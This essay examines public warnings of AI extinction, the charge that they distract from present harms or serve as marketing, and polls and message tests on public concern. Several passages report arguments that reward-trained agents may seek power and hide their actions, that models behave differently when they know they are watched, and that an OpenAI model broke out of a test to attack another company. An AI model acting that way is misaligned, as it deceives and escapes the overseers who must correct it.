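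*Using AI for defence.* AI can find software flaws and might detect an attack faster than people could. But the more a society relies on AI for protection, the harder it becomes to manage without it, so using AI to lower the risk of a catastrophic cyber attack could add to gradual disempowerment. An electricity company could limit this dependence by letting AI look for faults while its engineers regularly practise running the grid themselves. That practice costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until the AI fails, so a company under pressure from competitors would have an obvious reason to cut it.

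## Public warnings of extinction and the charge that they distract

Public warnings influence which of these policies governments consider. Since 2023, the most prominent warnings about AI have mentioned extinction. Critics say these warnings distract from harm that AI is already doing and help AI companies sell their products.

### The statement of May 2023

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause in developing more powerful AI. The quoted phrase could cover anything from mass unemployment to human extinction.

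The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, was far more specific. Its single 22-word sentence stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, professors from Chinese universities, and experts on pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The signatories also included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, although her own work stresses slow, accumulating harms.

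The organisers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because they wanted to show experts how many others shared that concern. The announcement *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* expresses the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming extreme. Signatories did not have to agree on how AI would cause extinction, how likely it was or what anyone should do about it. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that many prominent people took extinction seriously, but not evidence for any particular probability or policy.

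Early publicity was less precise than the statement itself. The press release was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two risks, whereas the statement compares only their priority. Roose's article used "extinction" in its headline and the broader term "existential threat" in its first sentence.

The language soon reached governments. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament all took up existential risk before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the Parliament that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech in October. But the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at Bletchley referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm"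 and did not mention extinction. Leaders were evidently more willing to use the word in speeches than in a text they had to negotiate with other governments.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords thought catastrophic risks less likely but did not rule them out.

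### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the views at 169 million within five days, though a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

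Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave the estimate of over 10% mentioned earlier. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks and an OpenAI researcher also published warnings, as did Paul Christiano when he announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. The table separates what they wrote, drawing on the posts quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) and the longer statements by Christiano and the OpenAI researcher.

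| Who | Words used | Outcome | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "could kill us all" | Extinction | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | "could kill all humans" | Extinction | Within the next decade |
| Marks | "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | Extinction, or something comparable that he did not specify | Possibly in the next few years |
| Christiano | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | Loss of control, after which most people could die | "In the very near term" |
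| *Personal Statement on AI Risk* | "a bad or nonexistent future" | Extinction or a bad future for survivors | No date |

Only Hubinger gave a probability of extinction. Coxon and Marks described what people who build AI believe, which is a claim about their colleagues as well as about AI. Hubinger was concerned about future systems. He considers the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

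Christiano and the OpenAI researcher gave reasons that others can examine. Christiano argues that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If AI also took over AI research, progress might become too fast for people to fix this. The OpenAI researcher argues that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so further tests will reveal almost nothing new about how the models would behave if nobody could stop them. Both arguments bear on whether people would lose control of AI, but neither shows that everyone would then die.

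### How headlines merged the outcomes

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) cited Christiano's remark about loss of control as support for Coxon. Loss of control could lead to extinction, but by Christiano's 2023 estimates, about half of AI takeovers would leave most people alive. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) left out the words "or similarly bad outcomes" when reporting Marks's view, so a warning about several outcomes appeared to be about only one.

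Maxwell's headline also reduced Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%", and her article added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in his post. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both gave the chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to do it, but Hubinger seems to have meant the chance that it happens.

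Those two readings can differ widely. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November Christiano saw a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He put the chance of an actual AI takeover in that time closer to 10%.

### The distraction charge

The most persuasive version of the distraction charge is that attention and resources are limited, which is true even if extinction is possible. Legislatures can pass only so many laws in a session, and research funders have fixed budgets. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, as Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, so one dramatic danger can draw attention away from several less dramatic ones.

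AI is already doing harm that people can document. A biased hiring program can reject a qualified applicant, an employer can replace staff with software, and a government can track its critics with facial recognition. If lawmakers spend a session on superintelligence, the people harmed wait another year for protection, and the practices become more entrenched. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first redirects money and legislators' attention. The Global Digital Compact article also objects to who decides, and quotes one of its authors accusing wealthy parties in richer countries of reducing future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

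Gradual harms may get less attention than the prospect of an apocalypse. Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* argues that people who let algorithms choose whom to hire or lend to will get worse at judging for themselves, and that fears of cataclysm obscure this. The essay also says AI is nowhere near able to plan and carry out an attack. That claim is now outdated, since models can break into a well-defended simulated network unaided, but the argument about judgement doesn't depend on it.

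*Nature* made the charge in a June 2023 editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction as hypothetical, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the warnings divert scarce time and money, because a danger can deserve attention and still get too much of it.

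*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction charge into steps. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. They would have to show that hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the hype kept people from dealing with present harms. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could explain both the investment and the alarm. Companies also have reasons to deal with immediate harms, because those harms can damage their brands.

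### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on readers. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, balanced for gender and political ideology:

- Study 1, in February 2024, with 3,000 Americans;
- Study 2, in May 2024, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons;
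- Study 3, in June 2024, with 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be consistent across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

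| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
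| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made readers somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In Study 1 that concern rose, perhaps because frightening news about AI makes people warier of it in general. Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

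One result does fit the distraction charge. In Study 2, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its estimate of +0.11 (p = 0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a large drop in concern unlikely but does not rule out a slight one. The "do not distract" in the paper's title is therefore a slightly stronger claim than the data support.

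The experiments are good evidence of how readers feel soon after seeing a few headlines. They are weaker evidence of the effects of months of coverage, partly because even the control group had lived through the news of 2023. Participants could also report worrying about every risk at once, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

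### Press coverage, money and lawmakers' time

Evidence about institutions is less complete. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often involved existential themes. This finding doesn't show whether that coverage displaced other stories, as the charge of distraction claims. A better test would count stories about biased or intrusive AI before and after a sudden event such as Coxon's resignation, and check whether they fell as stories about extinction rose.

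Grants for work on AI's present effects continued in the months after the 2023 statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that largely concerned AI's present effects. But grants take months to arrange, and these groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but a slower shift could still have followed.

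Governments have a mixed record of addressing present harms alongside extreme risks. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and the EU's AI Act restricts facial recognition and AI in hiring while also regulating systemic risk. But at the Bletchley summit, three of the four discussions of risk were about severe dangers from advanced AI, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government had said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. That is a reasonable division of labour if those processes get enough time and staff.

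In the autumn of 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which does not cover job losses, but vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of automated decisions about workers. This fits critics' fear that warnings of extinction distract from other harms. But such warnings may have had nothing to do with the veto. Employers had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom objected that it was too broad. He also signed a law on companion chatbots.

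### The marketing charge

Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies can gain from talking about the dangers of their product, which companies are usually expected to play down, because the danger is also proof of the product's power. On this argument, investors who believe a technology could end civilisation will readily believe that it can do office work. Serazio points out that AI companies spend enormous sums before they have a proven way to earn them back, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock-market listings worth a trillion dollars or more.

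He accepts that the risks may be real but thinks warnings can help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. This argument is harder to rebut than an accusation of lying, because proof that Coxon meant every word would not affect it.

The charge that these warnings promote AI companies is also hard to test. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, including products that organise book clubs or write fan letters. If fear of extinction attracted customers, one might expect companies to use it in their advertising. Investors may respond differently, but a warning could also lead them to expect lawsuits, strict regulation or a ban. The charge would be much stronger with evidence that valuations rose because of the warnings rather than because the products improved.

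VandeHei and Allen report a related suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that only dominant companies can afford to obey. A costly licensing system could have that effect, but the main duties in California's and New York's laws do not, because they exempt smaller rivals.

The distraction charge can serve commercial interests too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was then giving away the weights of its most capable models and would have lost a lot from strict limits on releasing them. Self-interest is as much a reason to discount Clegg's reassurance as it is to discount Amodei's warnings.

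### How the warners answer

Supporters of the 2023 statement denied that anyone had to choose between addressing extinction risk and present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted governments to face the possibility of extinction while they dealt with misinformation and malicious use, and the press release called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. His answer shows that the Center did not intend to distract anyone, though its campaign could still have had that effect.

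Coxon anticipated the marketing charge, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. If so, public warnings understate what insiders believe, whereas hype would exaggerate it. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but VandeHei and Allen say that dozens of people at the companies had sounded increasingly worried to them over several months.

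His finances give him some credibility. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from "juicing up" its valuation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as harshly. Someone who wanted those shares to rise would be unlikely to call the company irresponsible, although on Serazio's theory even that criticism might raise their value.

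Other people who resigned gave up future pay but could probably still profit if their former employers prospered. Hinton left Google in 2023, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Mills notes that researchers who had quit over safety, particularly at Google, had usually worked there for years and presumably kept their vested shares.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they have more obvious reasons to protect Anthropic. But Hubinger admits that the company has no plan for making its most ambitious product safe, which makes his post an odd advertisement. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", paddo reports, and then published his plan to slow the industry down. Critics can still object that Anthropic keeps building the technology it warns about. According to Stanciuc, Coxon's explanation is that researchers see the hazards but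 believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gives a different account of the resignation. Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but describes him as a long-standing believer in AI doom whose network helped stage a media campaign. If that is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that something inside the companies alarmed him, because he was already alarmed when he joined. The people who backed him may not be independent witnesses, since several worked at the same company and had probably discussed these ideas for years.

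Insiders know things that the public doesn't, because they work with unreleased models. VandeHei and Allen take the warnings seriously for this reason, but concede that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could check some of what insiders report, such as how often an unreleased model deceives its overseers, but they would have no comparable way to check Hubinger's 10%.

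## Which descriptions of AI risk move the public

Pollsters and campaigners have measured belief in AI risk, worry about it, support for policies and willingness to act, usually one or two at a time, and a message that raises one of these may not raise the others. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone without worrying about it much, just as many people don't worry much about asteroids. Someone who worries may still oppose regulation, and a supporter of regulation may never sign a petition or write to a politician. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made readers somewhat more worried, but we can't tell from a rating on a scale whether any of them would act.

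### American polls in September 2026

The highest figure that month came from a question about worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Together that makes 73%, but even a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned about it.

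In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives the figure as 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's title goes further than these answers, because the poll asked about belief, and people can see a moderate chance of something without being terrified of it. It is also unclear whether the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity expected it to happen.

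Neither the Quinnipiac poll nor the CBS News poll shows that people mainly fear AI acting by itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that harm could be anything from a robot injuring a worker to human extinction.

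Polls differ on how many people want to halt AI development, probably in large part because they offer different options. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause it, while in Quinnipiac's, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% chose. The CBS poll likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

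The polls give only weak support for attributing all this concern to the insiders' warnings earlier that month. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. In early October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Because this is a single poll taken after the warnings, it can't show how many people already held that view.

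### Liberals, conservatives and what the question measures

Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will wipe out humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

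The gap between the parties was even wider on a related question. In a poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was smaller on Politico's question about AI destroying humanity, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance.

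Who was in power may be part of the explanation. In late 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Since then, AI companies have worked closely with a Republican president who opposes strict regulation. If this explanation is right, liberals' worry about extinction may partly reflect distrust of the people in charge of AI, and it could fall again under a different government.

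Democrats and Republicans differ much less in their support for particular policies than in how worried they are. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey from June, found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. A campaigner who looked only at polls on worry could therefore underestimate Republican support for such a policy.

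### Belief without priority

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still don't treat it as a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

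These figures imply that roughly 7% of voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue (about 2 percentage points out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (about 4 out of 73). Rounding makes both shares uncertain, but belief in extinction seems to have had little effect on whether voters considered AI a top issue.

The low priority voters gave AI doesn't show that they don't care about it, because they could name only two issues. Someone who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first while caring a good deal about AI. Voters may also doubt that politicians can do anything about extinction. Americans gave a similarly low priority to preventing extinction from any cause in Coleman and colleagues' research, ranking it sixth out of eight aims.

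Naming AI in the question also matters, because people who would not have thought of AI themselves may still say they are concerned when a pollster brings it up. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

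### How wording changes support for oversight

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight on 10 and 11 June 2026. On five questions, voters chose between two approaches, and on the other three they said whether they supported or opposed a single proposal. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

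| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
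| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

A supporter of regulation could truthfully quote 78% and an opponent 59%. The 19-point range is partly due to differences in the policies the questions describe, not just their wording. For example, someone might want safety tests but not want national-security agencies to run them.

Two other comparisons in the survey show more clearly how support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. 57% of voters chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose the same ban, described in the same words, when the alternative was one with safety rules and job protections. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's won 63% against no regulation but only 21% against mandatory standards. Many of the people who chose a ban when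 the alternative was no rules evidently wanted some kind of control and had no milder option.

Even more people agreed with general statements. Besides the 86% who wanted an off switch, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, especially when the statement mentions no drawback. Quinnipiac's finding that 86% support independent safety standards is stronger evidence, because its question included the condition "even if it slows down AI development".

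None of this shows which outcome persuades people. The institute's description of mandatory standards mentioned both biological weapons and AI that evades human control, so a voter could have chosen it because of either. To find out which danger persuades people, researchers have to vary the danger and keep the request the same.

### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test in which 1,063 Americans chose among 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

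A test of this kind ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages could have come last and still have persuaded many people. Choosing a message in a survey is also weak evidence that someone would join a campaign.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People also underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, which makes rapid self-improvement by AI sound unrealistic. And they pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

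The third reason is the most convincing, partly because the paper's evidence counts against the first. Public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. People did not turn away from those stories, although they were also about death, and any parent can imagine losing a child.

The television film *The Day After* (1983) is a possible counterexample to the theory, because it helped turn many Americans against nuclear weapons by showing an attack that had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable, but it also implies that extinction messages could start to work if people saw AI do something alarming in real life.

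### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) describes it as a randomised controlled trial with 3,467 participants and 11 arguments about AI, including ones about environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. Environmental damage was most closely associated with willingness to act. Job losses, the problem people most often mention unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last.

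On the lab's index, extinction reportedly scored 14 and environmental harm 100. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each argument relative to the best one, so even the lowest score could represent a fair number of people willing to act. The score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act on extinction.

The trial reportedly also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people saw each. With groups that size and about a quarter signing, the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by around seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The trial is therefore better at separating the top of the ranking from the bottom than at ordering arguments with similar results.

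Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is weaker evidence than the ranking, because the lab could assign arguments at random but not emotions, and people already inclined to protest may also anger more easily. In the Rutgers survey, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If anger does lead to action, that rise is more important than any change in worry.

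Messages about jobs did best in the American test but only moderately well in the British one. The gap could reflect differences between the countries or between what the tests measured. People may agree that job losses are a serious problem without knowing what they could do about them, whereas they can object to a data centre at a council meeting.

### Starting with present harms

The research firm Engagious looked for a sequence of arguments instead of a single winner. In July and August 2026 it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who took "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message while they listen to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this order:

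1. present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy;
2. an emerging problem, the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face;
3. future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself;
4. specific government measures, such as testing, incident reports and a "kill switch".

In the first round, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible.

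The executives may have been unpersuasive whatever they claimed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But only 26% of respondents in Politico's poll thought those leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

The rounds were not a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For instance, it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious's summary also does not compare the recommended order with the reverse, so the tests show that the sequence can work but not that starting with present harms is better.

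Participants may also have concluded too much from the break-in. It made loss of control more believable, because it was good evidence that an AI model could get out of a test and attack another company, but it had no bearing on whether isolated communities could survive a hostile AI.

The most useful finding for a campaign that only wants regulation was that participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

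### From answers to action

On the surface, public action outside surveys fits the British ranking. In February 2026, around 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI, and half of those represented came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with harms that AI is already doing. In Seattle, by contrast, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres, according to Waging Nonviolence.

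This comparison favours data centres for reasons unrelated to the message. Sending an email takes less effort than marching, and a city council can block a building, whereas no single authority can stop AI development. Many of the objectors were also worried about their water and electricity, and might have opposed a steelworks just as strongly. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed having a nuclear power station there.

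The organisations behind the message tests have causes of their own. Trippenbach and colleagues say they want to mobilise the public. They also take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction message come last, although the result supports the strategy they recommend. Social Change Lab's grant application on Manifund, a charitable funding site, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. That fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the lab found that environmental arguments work best. This is a reason to want an independent repeat of the trial, though it isn't evidence that anyone distorted it. The lab reportedly registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

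In the same application, the lab warned that messages that work in controlled settings may fail to mobilise people in the real world. Study participants read a message because they are paid to, and they see no counter-arguments. The AI Policy Institute's questions, which asked people to choose between two policies, did include counter-arguments, but they measured opinions, not action.

All of these tests took place before September 2026. Since then, people who build AI have publicly warned of extinction, in warnings seen by millions. This could make the message more believable, or people could have grown tired of it. Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence in 2025 that public concern about existential risk was growing, but YouGov's figures now suggest it has grown among liberals. Repeating the British trial with the same 11 arguments would show whether extinction still comes last.

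### Why legislators may respond differently

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, has had some success by telling British legislators directly that AI could cause human extinction, the message that came last in both tests. More than 100 legislators from several parties have publicly backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

A legislator who meets a campaigner has time to ask how extinction would happen and what the government could do about it. Most people who read a message in a survey get no answers to these questions and have nothing to vote on. Dealing with unlikely disasters is also part of a legislator's job, but members of the public may reasonably leave it to someone else.

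ControlAI's record does not show that extinction is the best message for legislators. Nobody briefed a similar group on jobs or children for comparison, and the legislators who agreed to a meeting may already have been sympathetic. The statement they backed also appeals to national security and the benefits of more specialised AI. Politicians give up little by signing it, and by mid-2026 the British government had still not passed the law it called for.

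The two approaches could support each other. Legislators who understand the danger can draft suitable rules, but they may not spend time on them unless voters care. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will lead voters to press for action. No one has yet shown that this pressure would produce rules to reduce the risk of extinction. A government could respond to anger about jobs by paying for retraining, and to anger about data centres by making them use less water, without restricting the development of superintelligence.

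### Whether it is candid to lead with lesser harms

A campaigner might think extinction is by far the most important danger but talk to voters only about jobs, because that works better. Everything the campaigner tells them may be true, and people routinely choose arguments to suit their audience. A doctor who is mainly worried about cancer, for example, might persuade a teenager to stop smoking by mentioning bad breath.

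But the teenager knows that doctors worry about cancer, whereas a voter who hears only about jobs will assume jobs are the campaigner's main concern and judge the proposed policy accordingly. This matters most when the two concerns call for different policies. A treaty limiting the number of advanced chips makes sense to someone who fears superintelligence, but not as a way to protect call-centre workers. If the campaigner would lose interest in a policy that saved jobs but did nothing about extinction, the voter has been misled about what they are supporting.

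Engagious' sequence is more candid, because listeners hear about the catastrophic dangers before they hear what the government should do. Starting with something familiar is an ordinary way to teach. Engagious' summary does describe using the credibility gained from present concerns to introduce future ones. That would be objectionable if the speaker didn't care about the present harms, or implied that evidence for them was also evidence of extinction risk.

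Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm regardless of how common such harm is. They explain that people judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind, so a widely reported suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are. A campaigner who knows this and tells the story without indicating how common such deaths are is relying on the listener's mistake. The same objection applies to someone who stresses extinction to get attention but mainly wants rules on bias or privacy.

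Concealment is also a practical risk because several of the campaigners' strategy papers are public. Opponents can read them and tell a trade union that its new allies care mainly about something else. The London march avoided this because both groups organised it under their own names. A campaigner speaking alone could do much the same by saying, "I'm most afraid of extinction, but I think we should act on job losses too." None of the three message tests measured how much support that admission would gain or lose.
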